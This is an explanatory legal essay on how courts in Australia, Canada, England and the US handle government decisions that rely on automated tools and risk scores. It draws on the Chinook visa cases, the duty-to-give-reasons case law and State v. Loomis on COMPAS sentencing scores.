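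By 2024, Australian federal Acts contained 46 provisions that let computers make decisions, according to *Inquiry into the National Disability Insurance Scheme Amendment*, a submission to a Senate committee by Brennan, Sacher and Santow (2026). The researchers were concerned about a 2026 bill on the National Disability Insurance Scheme (NDIS), which funds support for people with permanent and significant disabilities. As introduced, the bill allowed the scheme's chief executive to use computer programs even for actions that involved exercising a discretion, making an evaluative judgment or forming a state of mind. The researchers knew of no earlier Australian law that expressly allowed discretionary decisions to be automated, and they asked Parliament to rule this out in most cases.

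The reference to a state of mind would meet the majority's objection in *Pintarich* by letting the law treat a program's output as if someone had thought about it. In July the House of Representatives added a duty to publish details of certain automated arrangements at least seven days before they start (Australian Department of Health, *Changes to the NDIS Amendment (Securing the NDIS for Future Generations) Bill*, 2026). The department's August summary, *Final changes to the NDIS Amendment (Securing the NDIS for Future Generations)* (2026), lists no further change on automation among the Senate's amendments. The bill received Royal Assent on 20 August, according to *What the 2026 NDIS law changes mean and what happens next* (2026), a guide from the disability organisation PWDA.

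Australia still has no general statute on automated government decisions. A royal commission recommended considering one in 2023, after the Robodebt scheme had raised unlawful welfare debts. Kate Chaney, an independent MP, introduced a bill for one in September 2026, the *Automated Decision-Making (ADM) Bill 2026* (2026). The Attorney-General is leading work on the government's own framework, according to iTnews' *Feds move to regulate automated decision-making*.

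Since July 2024, Australia's health department has used a tool to assess aged care funding packages for older people, and human assessors must accept the outcome it generates, Brennan and colleagues report. People had made 834 requests for review by March 2026. Whether this is dictation depends on who holds the power to decide. The arrangement looks like *Lavender* if the statute gives the decision to the assessor, but an assessor whose legal task is only to collect information for the tool has no decision to hand over.

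### How a court can tell that an official merely signed

The judges in *Pintarich* knew what Celantano had been thinking because he gave evidence, which the tax office relied on to avoid being bound by its own letter. But people who suspect that an official merely signed a decision rarely get to question that official.

In the 1930s, the US Secretary of Agriculture fixed the maximum fees that agents could charge for selling livestock at the Kansas City stockyards. The agents alleged that he had signed the order without hearing or reading any of the evidence and knew only what his staff had told him. In *Morgan v. United States* (1936), the Supreme Court held that this would be unlawful if the agents could prove it, because the statute required a full hearing. Chief Justice Hughes wrote that "the one who decides must hear." Assistants could collect, sift and analyse the evidence, but the person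 who decided had to consider it.

To apply this rule, a court would have to find out what the Secretary had done. By the time the dispute returned to the Supreme Court in 1941, lawyers had questioned the Secretary in court about how closely he had studied the record and what he had discussed with his staff. Justice Frankfurter wrote that this should never have happened, because nobody may question a judge about how the judge reached a judgment, and he thought courts should show administrators the same respect. Under the two rulings, people are entitled to a decision from someone who has considered the evidence, but they usually cannot question that person to check.

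Under the presumption of regularity, American judges assume that officials have done their duty properly unless there is clear evidence otherwise. In *Citizens to Preserve Overton Park v. Volpe* (1971), the Supreme Court added that when officials have made formal findings, a challenger must make a strong showing of bad faith or improper behaviour before questioning them about their reasoning. Without such findings, a court may need the officials' testimony to learn why they acted. An agency can therefore protect its officials from questioning by recording its reasons when it makes a decision.

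The presumption has a practical justification, since without it every refused application could lead to a trial about what the official was thinking. But it rests partly on experience of officials who had to read a file to decide it. A court has less reason to presume that an official read the file if the official could approve a recommendation without opening it.

In English judicial review, courts normally hear no oral evidence and seldom order the parties to disclose documents. Instead, a public body has a duty of candour. It must give the court a full account of the relevant facts and the reasoning behind the decision, even where this damages its case. If a parole board knew that its members never opened the files of prisoners with high risk scores, it would have to say so once that became relevant to the claim. A body that breaches the duty may have to pay costs.

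The duty depends on the public body knowing what happened and telling the truth about it. Sales suggests that the duty should apply before a claim begins in cases about automated systems, because a claimant who does not know how a system works can hardly show an arguable case. He also suggests that if there are signs of a systemic fault, a court could require the public body to explain how the system operates and what outcomes it produces. Courts already sometimes draw adverse inferences when a party fails to call a witness who could explain the facts.

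Software could make some of these facts easier to prove. Suppose the parole board's computer logs show that a member approved 60 refusals in an hour and opened none of the medical reports. A court could conclude, without examining the member's thoughts, that nobody had considered the medical evidence. Logs showing that the member spent half an hour on each file would help the board. But neither side can use such records unless the public body creates and keeps them.

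### The Chinook cases

Canadian visa applicants have faced this difficulty. In 2018, Canada's immigration department developed Chinook, an Excel-based processing tool, to deal with a growing number of applications for temporary visas. Chinook displays information from the department's main case system, such as age and marital status, in columns. A separate module offers ready-made reasons for refusal, which the officer can adapt. According to the department, Chinook neither decides applications nor recommends outcomes. If so, applicants would find it hard to claim dictation, because the officer has no recommendation to obey.

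In *Haghshenas* (2023), an Iranian who had been refused a work permit argued that the refusal rested on artificial intelligence in the form of Chinook. Justice Brown found that a visa officer had made the decision. He accepted that artificial intelligence had assembled some of the input, but thought that, with or without it, the court's task was to judge whether the decision was reasonable on the record. He dismissed the case.

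Brown's approach works well if the complaint is that the tool led to a bad decision, but less well if the complaint is that the officer did not decide. In *Lavender*, Mr Justice Willis held the refusal unlawful because the wrong minister had settled it, so he did not need to ask whether it was reasonable to protect good farmland from gravel digging. A reasonable visa refusal could have the same fault, and a court that looked only at its reasonableness would miss it.

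*Mehrara* (2024) is the fullest of these rulings on the tool itself. The Federal Court of Canada heard extensive evidence about how Chinook works. Fatemah Mehrara, an Iranian with a background in chemical engineering, had a place on a management course at a Canadian university. She planned to take her son while her husband stayed in Iran. A visa officer refused her a study permit, doubting that she would leave Canada afterwards. The officer's file notes recorded that the application had been processed with the help of Chinook.

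Mehrara won because the officer's reasons were inadequate. The officer thought that Mehrara's ties to Iran would weaken if she travelled with her son, but did not explain why, given that her husband was staying behind. The officer also could not see how the course fitted her career, although Mehrara had explained in her study plan that the pandemic had halted her production business and that she wanted management skills to run a new one. Justice Battista held that the officer had to explain why this detailed evidence was unconvincing.

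Her challenge to Chinook failed. She and her son, also an applicant, argued that Chinook had fettered the officer's discretion. They pointed out that the officer had not produced the user manuals and had sworn a statement very similar to another officer's, and they estimated that the officer had had little time to read the applications. Battista called the claim speculative. Lawyers might have supplied the similar wording, and the time estimate rested on untested assumptions that the government disputed. He found, quoting a description from *Raja* (2023), that the department did not intend Chinook "to process, assess evidence, or make decisions on applications".

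The applicants also asked the court to drop the presumption that officers had considered all the evidence in every Chinook case. They feared an officer who saw a convenient summary would not read the documents behind it. Battista kept the presumption but said it should not be hard to overcome when officers fail to discuss important evidence in their reasons.

The narrower argument succeeded because Mehrara needed only her application and the officer's notes to show that the reasons were inadequate, and she had both. To show that Chinook had fettered the officer's discretion, she needed evidence of what the officer saw on the screen, what the officer read and how the display affected the outcome. An applicant can therefore win without proving anything about the software, and no one may find out whether it contributed to the mistake.

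Much of the missing evidence no longer existed. Officers can record working notes in Chinook as they go through a file, but at the end of each day the department deleted everything the tool had generated. The court's rules allow an applicant to request relevant documents, but the applicants said a request would have been pointless because nothing was left to produce.

Battista decided that the court did not need the notes in this case. A Chinook manual compares them to sticky notes, and he regarded them as passing thoughts that the officer's final reasons had replaced. He also feared that judicial review would become unworkable if courts examined every thought an official had written down. This is a fair objection when the complaint is about the quality of the reasons. But someone who claims that an official never considered the case needs evidence of what the official did before writing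 the reasons, and working notes might provide it. They might also help the department by showing that the officer had looked carefully at the file.

Battista was more concerned about the "risk indicators" that Chinook can display, which warn officers about patterns the department has detected in past applications. A separate tool finds these patterns by searching the department's records, including those of people who later turned out to have misrepresented their circumstances. Such a warning brings in information from outside the application, so it resembles a risk score more than a column showing the applicant's age does. The system had recorded no risk indicator for Mehrara, and her officer testified that she did not know what the indicators were.

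Battista said the court might need more of the record in a case with a risk indicator. He added that the daily deletion "may not reflect best practice", because the duty to justify public decisions would mean little if nobody could understand how officials had made them. But he did not order the department to keep the material. He sent the applications back for a different officer to decide and did not bar that officer from using Chinook.

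## The duty to give reasons

Fatemah Mehrara won her case because the visa officer had not explained the refusal properly, not because she proved anything about Chinook. The duty to give reasons may be the most practical protection for people in her position, but the law does not always impose that duty, and an official can sometimes meet it in a few lines.

### When officials owe reasons

English law has no general duty to give reasons, but many statutes require them for particular decisions, and judges impose a duty where fairness requires it. The leading judgment is the House of Lords' 1993 decision in *R v Home Secretary, ex parte Doody*, which is free to read on BAILII.

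Murderers received a mandatory life sentence, and the Home Secretary decided how many years each had to serve as punishment. The trial judge and the Lord Chief Justice advised him in confidence. In sample periods between 1984 and 1988, he set a longer term than the trial judge had recommended in 30% to 60% of cases. The prisoner received a date for a first review but no explanation, which Lord Mustill compared to hearing from a "distant oracle".

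Mustill held that it was unfair to refuse reasons, because the length of the term was the most important thing in the prisoner's life and other prisoners routinely learned the reasons for their sentences. Without reasons, the prisoner could also hardly find out whether the Home Secretary had made an error that a court could correct. The government replied that prisoners knew the facts of their own crimes and could work out the reasoning. Mustill answered that they did not know what the judge and the Home Secretary had made of those facts. The same answer applies to a parole board that says a prisoner who knows their own criminal record can work out why a risk score was high.

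The prisoner was also entitled to learn the gist of the judges' advice before the Home Secretary decided, because a prisoner cannot respond to advice they have not seen. This applied even though the advice was not binding, because the Home Secretary took it into account. A parole board that treats a score as one factor among many is in a similar position to the Home Secretary.

The government told Parliament in July 1993 that the Home Secretary would have to give reasons for departing from the judges' advice (Hansard, 1993). In *Dover District Council v CPRE Kent* (2017), the UK Supreme Court likewise thought the common law would typically require councillors to give reasons when they approved a controversial development against their officers' advice and in breach of important policies. This makes sense because the advice may already explain a decision that follows it. But if officials had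 to explain only their departures from a score, following it would be less work than departing from it. Mustill's reasoning was broader than the government's summary, since he thought fairness required the Home Secretary to give reasons whether or not he agreed with the judges.

Other systems, like Wisconsin's sentencing law, start from a wider duty to give reasons. The US Administrative Procedure Act generally requires a federal agency to state briefly why it denied a written application. The right to good administration in the EU's Charter of Fundamental Rights obliges EU institutions to give reasons, and a similar general principle binds national authorities when they apply EU law. Canadian courts require reasons for many decisions that have serious consequences for the person concerned. Some newer statutes give a separate right to an explanation of an automated decision.

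### What reasons are for

Having to write reasons disciplines the decision-maker. A board member who writes "We do not accept the medical evidence because" may find no good way to finish the sentence. Reasons also let the person affected check the reasoning and, if necessary, challenge the decision in court, which was Mustill's main practical concern.

Jerry Mashaw, an American scholar of administrative law, connects giving reasons with respect for people in *Reasoned Administration* (2007). An authority that uses power over people without explanation treats them as objects to manage, not as people capable of understanding and disputing what it has done. Giving reasons shows respect even when the reasons do not change the outcome. A prisoner with no prospect of release still has an interest in being told why by someone who has considered the case.

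Reasons also guide later decisions. Frederick Schauer, a legal philosopher, argued in *Giving Reasons* (1995) that a reason is normally more general than the result it supports. Someone who refuses a request "because it is raining" is committed, at least provisionally, to refusing the same request on other rainy days. Schauer thought that a decision-maker who is unsure about future cases may sensibly avoid this commitment by not giving reasons.

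His argument shows a problem with giving "the system recommended it" as a reason. If this is the board's whole reason, it commits the board to refusing release whenever the system recommends refusal, which is close to the fixed rule that the law of fettering forbids. If the board does not always follow the system, it must have had some further reason for following it this time, and it has not told the prisoner what that reason was.

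### What makes reasons adequate

The English standard comes from the House of Lords' decision in *South Bucks District Council and another v. Porter* (2004). Mrs Porter, a 62-year-old Romany woman, had lived since 1985 in a mobile home on protected Green Belt land without planning permission. An inspector granted her permission to stay because she was seriously ill, moving would disrupt her treatment, and she had no other site. The Court of Appeal quashed the permission and called for "a much fuller analysis" of why her hardship outweighed the policy.

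The House of Lords restored the inspector's decision to grant Mrs Porter planning permission. Lord Brown said that reasons must be intelligible and adequate. They must enable the reader to understand why the official made the decision and what the official concluded on the main disputed issues. They may be brief and need not mention every relevant consideration, but they must not leave a substantial doubt about whether the official misunderstood the law or failed to reach a rational decision. A challenger must also show that the inadequacy caused real prejudice. Lord Brown accepted that another inspector might have refused Mrs Porter permission, but he saw "no mystery as to what moved the inspector" to grant it.

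*Porter* was a planning case, but courts now apply its standard throughout public law. The standard is not demanding, and Lord Brown said he hoped his summary would discourage challenges. Lord Bridge had earlier feared that a stricter rule would test officials' drafting skill rather than the substance of their reasoning. That concern is stronger now that a language model can do the drafting.

An official may also adopt someone else's reasons. In *Dover*, the UK Supreme Court said that if councillors accept their officers' recommendation, the officers' report may be all the explanation the law requires. But the councillors in that case had approved 521 homes on a protected landscape, although their officers recommended a limit of 365. They also believed that screening would minimise the damage, although the officers thought landscaping would be largely ineffective. The minutes recorded the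 councillors' fear that the officers' restrictions could make the scheme unviable, but not why they rejected their advisers' contrary view or why they expected the screening to work. The court quashed the permission.

American courts require agencies to show a rational connection between the facts and their choice. In *Motor Vehicle Manufacturers Association v. State Farm* (1983), the federal road safety agency had cancelled a rule that required airbags or automatic seat belts in new cars. It reasoned that manufacturers would mostly install automatic belts that people could detach, so the rule might save few lives. The US Supreme Court found this inadequate because the agency had not considered requiring airbags alone, and so had failed to address an important part of the problem. The agency's lawyers could not supply the missing reasons later in court.

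Canadian law gives particular weight to the arguments of the person affected. In *Vavilov* (2019), the registrar of citizenship had cancelled the citizenship certificate of Alexander Vavilov, who was born in Toronto to two Russian spies living under false names. A statute denied citizenship by birth to the children of a foreign government's employees. Vavilov argued that this covered only employees with diplomatic privileges. The registrar adopted an analyst's report that did not address the strongest points in favour of that reading, and the Supreme Court of Canada found the decision unreasonable. The Court said that where the law requires reasons, the official must actually justify the outcome, not just reach a defensible one. The reasons must address the person's central arguments, and must do more when the consequences are severe.

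### Reasons that are not the real ones

Officials may have had one reason for a decision and offer another in court. In *Securities and Exchange Commission v. Chenery Corporation* (1943), the U.S. Supreme Court considered a good argument that was made too late. The managers of a utility holding company bought 12,407 of its preferred shares while the commission was considering plans to reorganise it. The commission approved a plan under which other preferred shareholders would receive stock in the new company, but the managers would get back only what they had paid, plus 4% interest. The commission found no dishonesty and based its decision on what it took to be settled judge-made rules about people in positions of trust.

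No such rule prevented the managers from buying shares. The commission's lawyers then argued that its long experience of reorganisations justified treating managers strictly. Justice Frankfurter replied that a court must judge an agency's order on the grounds the agency relied on. Congress had given the policy judgment to the commission, and a court that upheld the order on a ground the commission had not adopted would be making that judgment itself.

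Stack (2007), in *The Constitutional Foundations of Chenery*, points out that the rule is unusual. American courts regularly uphold statutes on grounds that Congress never stated, and an appeal court may uphold a lower court's judgment even if the lower court gave the wrong reasons. But a court may uphold an agency's decision only on the grounds the agency gave when it made the decision. If a federal agency had refused someone because of a score, its lawyers could not defend the refusal by finding better evidence in the file.

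In *Department of Commerce v. New York* (2019), the official gave a reason at the time of the decision, but it was not the true one. Commerce Secretary Wilbur Ross decided to ask about citizenship in the 2020 census, saying that the Justice Department had requested the data to enforce voting rights law. The evidence showed that he had wanted the question since early in his tenure, and that his staff had looked for a department willing to request it. By five votes to four, the US Supreme Court found that the stated reason "seems to have been contrived" and sent the matter back. The majority thought that a decision to ask the question could have been reasonable on the evidence. It also accepted that officials may have unstated motives alongside a genuine reason, but the duty to give reasons would achieve nothing if courts accepted invented ones.

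### Explanation, reason and justification

When an official refuses someone after seeing a risk score, people who ask why may want any of three things: a causal explanation of how the model produced the score from its inputs, the reason that actually led the official to refuse, or a justification showing that the facts and the statute support the refusal.

The decided cases show that an official's actual reason, the reason he states and a legally sufficient justification can all differ. In *Chenery*, the commission may have had a justification, but it had not acted on it. In *Department of Commerce*, Ross offered a justification that was not his reason. In *Lavender*, the housing minister stated his real reason, which was his colleague's objection, but the statute did not allow him to let that objection decide the appeal.

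A causal explanation is even further from what these cases require. Williams gives the example of HP Sauce, which one analysis found to be the favourite brand of people who voted for Brexit in 2016. Suppose an official had to decide which way someone had voted. A model might predict this well from purchases of the sauce, and its developer might explain exactly how much each bottle contributed to the prediction. The explanation would be complete, but it would not show that the law allowed the official to decide the case on that basis. Galetta and Hofmann (2023) make a similar point about EU administration in *Evolving AI-based automation*, noting that algorithms calculate outcomes from correlations in past data and that their developers do not necessarily build in any justification for a decision.

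Suppose the company behind the parole board's score published its whole formula, and the board attached the calculation to every refusal. A prisoner could check that their score was 8, but would still not know why the board thought an 8 made detention necessary when 45 in every 100 people with that score were not rearrested within two years. The formula does not include that reason, because the board has to decide how much risk the public should bear.

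The distinction also helps officials who use opaque systems. Judges have never asked for a causal account of an official's brain processes, so it would be odd to reject every decision that relied on a model nobody could fully explain. A board could write: "Of people with your score, 55% were rearrested within two years. We looked for anything in your file that made you a lower risk and found nothing. Given the seriousness of your past offences, we consider that chance too high." This could be a proper reason even if the board could not say how the model had produced a score of 8, provided that the board had looked through the file and the score measured something relevant to public protection. Williams nevertheless expects courts to reject systems that are too opaque where someone's liberty is at stake. She relies on *Bourgass* (2015), in which the UK Supreme Court held that prisoners in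 segregation were entitled to genuine and meaningful disclosure of the reasons, and that general statements about their behaviour or risk were not enough.

### One refusal letter in three versions

Suppose the prisoner with a score of 8 is serving a sentence for blackmail. He argues that since his stroke he cannot walk unaided and is no longer dangerous. The statute allows release if the board is satisfied that detention is no longer necessary to protect the public. The shortest version of the board's letter reads:

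> The Board refuses your application for release. The system rated you high risk.

The letter fails the *Porter* standard because it does not mention the main disputed issue, which was whether the stroke had made the prisoner safe. He cannot tell whether the board rejected the medical evidence, overlooked it or thought it had to follow the score. He has the same difficulty as the prisoners in *Doody* and is plainly worse off for not knowing.

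The board's best defence would be *Dover*. It could argue that if councillors can adopt their officers' report, a board can adopt a system's recommendation. But councillors who accept a planning officer's report can endorse the arguments in it, and a score of 8 contains none. The short letter would be adequate only if the legislature had made the score itself the test, so that a high rating was all the board had to establish.

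A more helpful board might add the inputs:

> The Board refuses your application for release. The system rated you high risk, with a score of 8 out of 10. The factors that raised your score most were your age at first arrest (15), the number of arrests since then and your history of drug use.

This is useful because the prisoner can now object if the police first arrested him at 25 or if the arrests include his brother's. As a statement of reasons, however, it is hardly better than the short letter. The danger is that it looks thorough but explains only the score, not the board's reasoning about release. The letter might still help the prisoner in court, because every listed factor dates from before the stroke, which suggests that the board did not consider his health. Under *State Farm*, the board has missed an important part of the problem, and under *Vavilov* it has not answered his central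 argument.

The remaining version does without the list:

> You sent other men to threaten shopkeepers who would not pay you. You told us you have been unable to walk unaided since your stroke in March, and we accept the medical report that confirms this. But you never made the threats in person. In July you telephoned a former associate and asked him to visit one of the shopkeepers. You said you wanted to apologise. We do not believe you, because in the recording you told him to "remind him what he owes". You made that call although the prison had forbidden it, so we do not think a ban on contact would protect the shopkeepers if we released you. Your score of 8 does not reflect your health, and we gave it little weight. We are not satisfied that detention is no longer necessary to protect the public.

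The letter is short enough for a busy board to write, and it would very probably satisfy all the standards above. In it, the board states its conclusion about the stroke and explains why the stroke did not settle the matter. The prisoner knows that he can dispute the meaning of the July call, and he knows what might help next time. A court would not quash the refusal just because another board might have believed him.

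The letter must also give the board's actual reasons. If a panel member approved the system's recommendation in a minute, and a colleague later searched the file for supporting facts, the letter could contain only correct facts and still misstate why the board refused. That is the fault in *Department of Commerce*, and the prisoner could not detect it by reading the letter. A board that relied heavily on the score would also have to say so, even if omitting it would make the letter more persuasive.

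### Reasons supplied after the decision

A board that gave a prisoner only brief reasons might try to supply fuller ones after the prisoner sues. English courts are wary of this. The UK Human Rights Blog's *When a decision-maker gives retro-reasons* (2013) describes their approach as one side of a bargain. Courts hearing judicial review claims seldom take oral evidence, so they generally accept the public authority's account of the facts. In return, they hold the authority to its formal record of the decision and distrust later accounts, which may be what it wishes it had said.

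In *R v Westminster City Council, ex parte Ermakov* (1995), a man who had moved from Greece applied to the council for housing as a homeless person. The council asked people in Greece to corroborate his account, received no reply and refused him. After he went to court, a council officer said the real reason was that the applicant had accommodation available in Greece. The Court of Appeal refused to admit this evidence and held that he was entitled to have the decision quashed.

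Officials may still clarify what they meant. In *Inclusion Housing* (2020), the High Court distinguished evidence that clarifies the original reasons from evidence that contradicts them or adds wholly new ones. It told judges to be especially careful with anything written after a claim has begun, because people naturally defend a decision under attack. Records made before the decision do not need the same caution. The parole board could therefore use minutes showing that the panel had discussed the stroke and the July telephone call, as long as the minutes were consistent with the letter. Without minutes, a member's witness statement might become what the judge in *Ioannou v Secretary of State for Communities and Local Government* (2014) called "a backdoor second decision letter."

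Winning on this ground may not change the outcome. After *Chenery*, the commission reconsidered the case and treated the managers the same way for a new reason, and the U.S. Supreme Court upheld the result in 1947. English judges must normally refuse a remedy if it is highly likely that the error made no substantial difference to the outcome. But when a court does send a decision back, someone at the agency has to look at the case again and may see it differently.

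Sales thinks that judges should be as suspicious as ever of officials who change the reasons they have already given, even when the decision was automated. But where officials gave no reasons when they made the decision, English courts have sometimes accepted later ones, and he suggests that in principle courts should be readier to do so for automated systems. Such systems often cannot easily give reasons immediately, and making them do so could lose some of the speed for which the government adopted them. He adds that courts should examine later reasons carefully, especially when the official responsible for the system cannot personally explain the result.

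The objection to accepting late reasons more readily for automated decisions is that the public body chose the system. A department that buys software that doesn't explain its results has created its own difficulty, and it is hard to see why the person affected should suffer for it. That person needs the reasons promptly, because a claimant in England normally has at most three months to seek judicial review. Accepting late reasons more readily would also weaken departments' incentive to buy software that provides explanations. Sales himself notes that a well-built system can leave a good audit trail.

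His suggestion is more persuasive for causal explanations than for officials' reasons, because officials may have reputations to protect. If the department has kept the inputs and the exact version of the software, an engineer can often run the case again a year later and get the same score. The engineer's account of how the model calculated the score may then be as reliable as one given on the day. For complex models, the account may be only an approximation, so a court would still need to know how the engineer produced it.

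An official's reasons cannot be recovered in this way. In *Dover*, the council asked to supply its missing reasons retrospectively, though it had not managed to formulate them in the three years since granting permission. The court thought this perhaps showed how hard it was to reconstruct a committee's thinking from its minutes. A parole board would have the same difficulty if its members had approved a recommendation without recording what they thought of the stroke. The company that supplied the score could tell the court why it was 8, but not why the board had refused release.

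## State v. Loomis

A Wisconsin judge sent Eric Loomis to prison in 2013 and, in open court, cited a COMPAS risk score as one of his reasons. When Loomis challenged the sentence, the judge said the score had made no difference to it. In *State of Wisconsin v. Eric L. Loomis*, the Wisconsin Supreme Court accepted that explanation and allowed judges to keep considering such scores. It also set limits on their use, and the sentencing judge appears to have exceeded one of them.

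### The plea and the sentence

On 11 February 2013, someone fired a gun from a car in La Crosse, Wisconsin. The prosecution said Loomis had been driving and charged him with five offences, including recklessly endangering safety and possessing a firearm as a convicted felon. Loomis said he had driven the car only after the shooting. In May he pleaded guilty to two of the less serious charges, attempting to flee a traffic officer and driving a vehicle without its owner's consent.

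The prosecution dropped the other three charges but had them "read in". Under this Wisconsin practice, the judge may consider the dropped charges when choosing a sentence, up to the maximum for the offences the defendant has admitted, which in this case was seventeen and a half years. In return, the prosecution promises not to bring the dropped charges again.

Loomis's lawyer pointed out that the DNA on the gun was not Loomis's and that the police had found no gunpowder residue on him (Rosenberg, 2015, *Brief of Defendant-Appellant*). Judge Scott Horne nevertheless thought the prosecution's account fitted the facts better. He sentenced Loomis on the basis that Loomis had at least been in the car during the shooting.

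Before the sentencing, a corrections officer prepared a background report on Loomis and attached a COMPAS assessment. Its bar chart showed his risks of reoffending before trial, reoffending in general and reoffending violently, each on a scale of one to ten, and all three were high. The assessment also listed 21 questions and answers about his record. According to the answers, he had 12 earlier arrests, had been charged or arrested again four times while on probation, and had gone back into custody at least five times while on parole.

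The officer's report recommended using the scores to identify people who would benefit from help and to choose conditions of supervision. It also warned that the scores "are not intended to determine the severity of the sentence" or whether an offender goes to prison.

At the hearing on 12 August 2013, the prosecutor cited the high scores anyway and called them factors in determining the appropriate sentence. Horne's explanation was broader. The US government's 2017 *Brief for the United States as Amicus Curiae*, by Wall, Blanco and colleagues, describes how he reviewed Loomis's criminal record at length, along with his sporadic work history and treatment needs. He called the crime extremely serious and criticised Loomis for minimising his part in it.

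Horne then told Loomis that COMPAS had identified him as "an individual who is at high risk to the community". He said he was "ruling out probation" because of the seriousness of the crime and because Loomis's history, his record under supervision and "the risk assessment tools that have been utilized" suggested an extremely high risk of reoffending. He sentenced Loomis to six years in prison, two for fleeing the officer and four for taking the car, followed by five years of supervision.

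### The judge's later explanation

Loomis asked for a new sentencing hearing. His expert witness, the forensic psychologist David Thompson, testified that COMPAS was not designed for decisions about imprisonment. He thought a judge who used it that way ran a "tremendous risk" of overestimating how dangerous someone was. He added that the court did not know how COMPAS compared Loomis with other people, or even whether those people came from Wisconsin, New York or California.

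Horne refused the request in January 2015. He agreed that risk assessments raise "legitimate issues" in settings where they may carry substantial weight, such as bail, but said the assessment had not carried such weight here. He had worked through the usual sentencing factors, concluded that Loomis was likely to reoffend, and only then noted that the score was consistent with his view. He said the sentence "would have been exactly the same" if the report had not mentioned the assessment.

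The judge gave this explanation almost 17 months after the sentence, in answer to a challenge. English courts are most careful about accepting new reasons when they are offered late and in response to a challenge. The explanation does not contradict what he said in 2013, since a score listed among his reasons may only have confirmed the others. But he did not say so at the time. It is also difficult for anyone to know what they would have decided if they had not seen the score.

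The Wisconsin Court of Appeals apparently took a different view of what Horne had done. According to Rosenberg, it found that Horne had relied on the score and that the state had abandoned its argument to the contrary. It asked the state's Supreme Court to rule on whether due process prohibits judges from relying on COMPAS at sentencing, and did not decide the case itself.

### Three due process claims

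On 13 July 2016, all seven justices of the Wisconsin Supreme Court ruled against Loomis. Justice Ann Walsh Bradley wrote the main opinion. Loomis's three claims concerned only the risk scores, not the separate part of the assessment that covers a person's needs.

Loomis first argued that he had a right to a sentence based on accurate information. Northpointe kept COMPAS's method secret, so he could not check how the tool had weighed the facts about him. He relied on *Gardner v. Florida* (1977), in which the US Supreme Court set aside a death sentence because the trial judge had used a report that the defence had not fully seen.

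Bradley thought the comparison failed because Loomis and Horne had the same copy of the assessment. Loomis could check the 21 answers about his record, correct any mistakes, and argue that other facts showed the scores to be wrong. This deals with errors in the inputs. If Loomis had 9 earlier arrests instead of 12, he could have said so, but he could not find out how much that would have changed his score or whether Northpointe had weighted arrests sensibly. Wall and colleagues, who defended the ruling, accepted that an undisclosed method creates at least the possibility of a flaw that a defendant cannot effectively answer with other evidence.

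Loomis also claimed a right to an individualised sentence. COMPAS predicts how groups behave, and he argued that the judge had sentenced him for what people like him tend to do. Bradley took this concern seriously and quoted Wisconsin's corrections department, which explains that a young, unemployed person with an early first arrest and a history of failing on supervision will get a medium or high score for violence even if they have never committed a violent offence. The department expects its own staff to disagree with the tool in about 10% of cases because of circumstances the tool does not account for.

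She concluded that a sentence could still be individualized if the judge considered the score alongside other information and was willing to disregard it when it did not fit the defendant. In her view, a judge who knows more about a defendant can better tailor the sentence. But she said that using a score as the determinative factor would raise due process problems.

The third claim concerned gender. Men reoffend more often than women on average, and COMPAS took account of this, but the two sides disagreed about how. Loomis thought being male directly raised his score. The state said the corrections department gave men and women the same assessment and then compared each person with a reference group of their own sex. If the state was right, the practice may have helped Loomis, because a man will usually rank lower among men than in a mixed group.

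The court did not settle which description was correct. Bradley held that using gender made the scores more accurate, which benefits defendants as well as the justice system, and that Loomis had not shown that Horne actually relied on gender in choosing the sentence. Loomis had cited *Craig v. Boren* (1976), in which the US Supreme Court struck down an Oklahoma law that let women buy weak beer at 18 but made men wait until 21, despite statistics on young men's drinking. But that case was about equal protection, the constitutional guarantee against unjustified discrimination by the state. Loomis had not made an equal protection claim, though a defendant who did might fare better.

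### The rules for using a score

Having rejected all three claims, the court restricted what judges may do with COMPAS. Judges may treat a risk score as one relevant factor when they consider sending a low-risk offender to an alternative to prison, when they assess whether an offender could live safely in the community under supervision, and when they set the terms of probation or respond to violations. They may not use a risk score:

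- to determine whether an offender goes to prison;
- to determine how severe the sentence is;
- as the determinative factor in deciding whether supervision in the community would be safe and effective.

The corrections department had already stated the first two limits in its report on Loomis, and the court added the third. Bradley thought COMPAS was a poor guide to the length of a sentence because a sentence also has to punish and deter. She drew on *Malenchik v. State* (2010), in which the Indiana Supreme Court said judges may use such scores to decide how an offender serves a sentence but not its overall length.

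The court also required judges to explain which other factors "independently support the sentence imposed". And it required the background report to list these limits whenever someone attaches a COMPAS assessment, together with five cautions:

- Northpointe has treated COMPAS as proprietary and does not disclose how it weighs factors or calculates scores.
- The scores use group data, so they can identify groups of high-risk offenders but not a particular high-risk individual.
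- Some studies have raised questions about whether the scores disproportionately classify minority offenders as higher risk.
- COMPAS compares defendants with a national sample, and nobody has yet completed a study to check it on Wisconsin's population. Tools of this kind need constant monitoring as populations change.
- Northpointe developed COMPAS to help corrections departments with treatment, supervision and parole, not for sentencing.

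Bradley expected these cautions to change. If researchers tested COMPAS in Wisconsin, for example, the report should give their results or drop the warning. She also said the court could not judge the scientific reliability of the studies it cited, including ProPublica's analysis of racial differences in Florida, which Northpointe disputed.

The last caution limits how far the ruling applies beyond sentencing. Parole decisions are one of the intended uses of COMPAS, so the prisoner in the earlier examples could rely on the court's remarks about secrecy and group data, but not on its argument that a risk score is poorly suited to the decision.

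### Prison, probation and the score

The court's first prohibition is hard to reconcile with Loomis's own sentencing. Horne was choosing between probation and prison, and he named the risk tools among his reasons for ruling out probation. On an ordinary reading, he used the score to help decide whether Loomis should go to prison.

Bradley concluded that the score "was not determinative" in deciding whether Loomis should go to prison, how severe his sentence should be or whether he could be supervised in the community. Horne had the corrections department's warning in front of him, so he knew of the first two limits. Although he mentioned the score, she thought that he gave it "little or no weight". He had also discussed the seriousness of the crime, Loomis's criminal record and his failures on supervision, and he later said that he would have passed the same sentence without the score. Loomis's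 lawyer told the court that he would not have challenged the sentence if Horne had never referred to COMPAS.

This conclusion softens the first two rules. As written, those two look like complete bans. Only the third uses the phrase "determinative factor", which implies that a score may count towards the decision as long as it does not settle it. But when Bradley applied the rules to Horne, she asked under all three whether the score had been determinative.

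Perhaps using a score "to determine whether an offender is incarcerated" always meant letting the score settle that question. This reading would make the opinion more consistent, because the court allows judges to consider a low score when diverting someone from prison, which is plainly a decision about prison. But it would weaken the corrections department's warning, with which the court said it agreed, because a high score could then count in favour of prison whenever the judge also had other reasons, as judges usually do.

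On a stricter reading, judges could treat a low score as a reason against prison but could not treat a high score as a reason for it. That would be a sensible rule for a tool intended to guide treatment and supervision. But it does not fit the rest of the opinion, which also lets judges consider a score when they ask whether an offender could live safely in the community. A judge who answers no will usually choose prison. The court did not explain how a judge could consider a high score when assessing safety but ignore it when deciding whether to impose prison.

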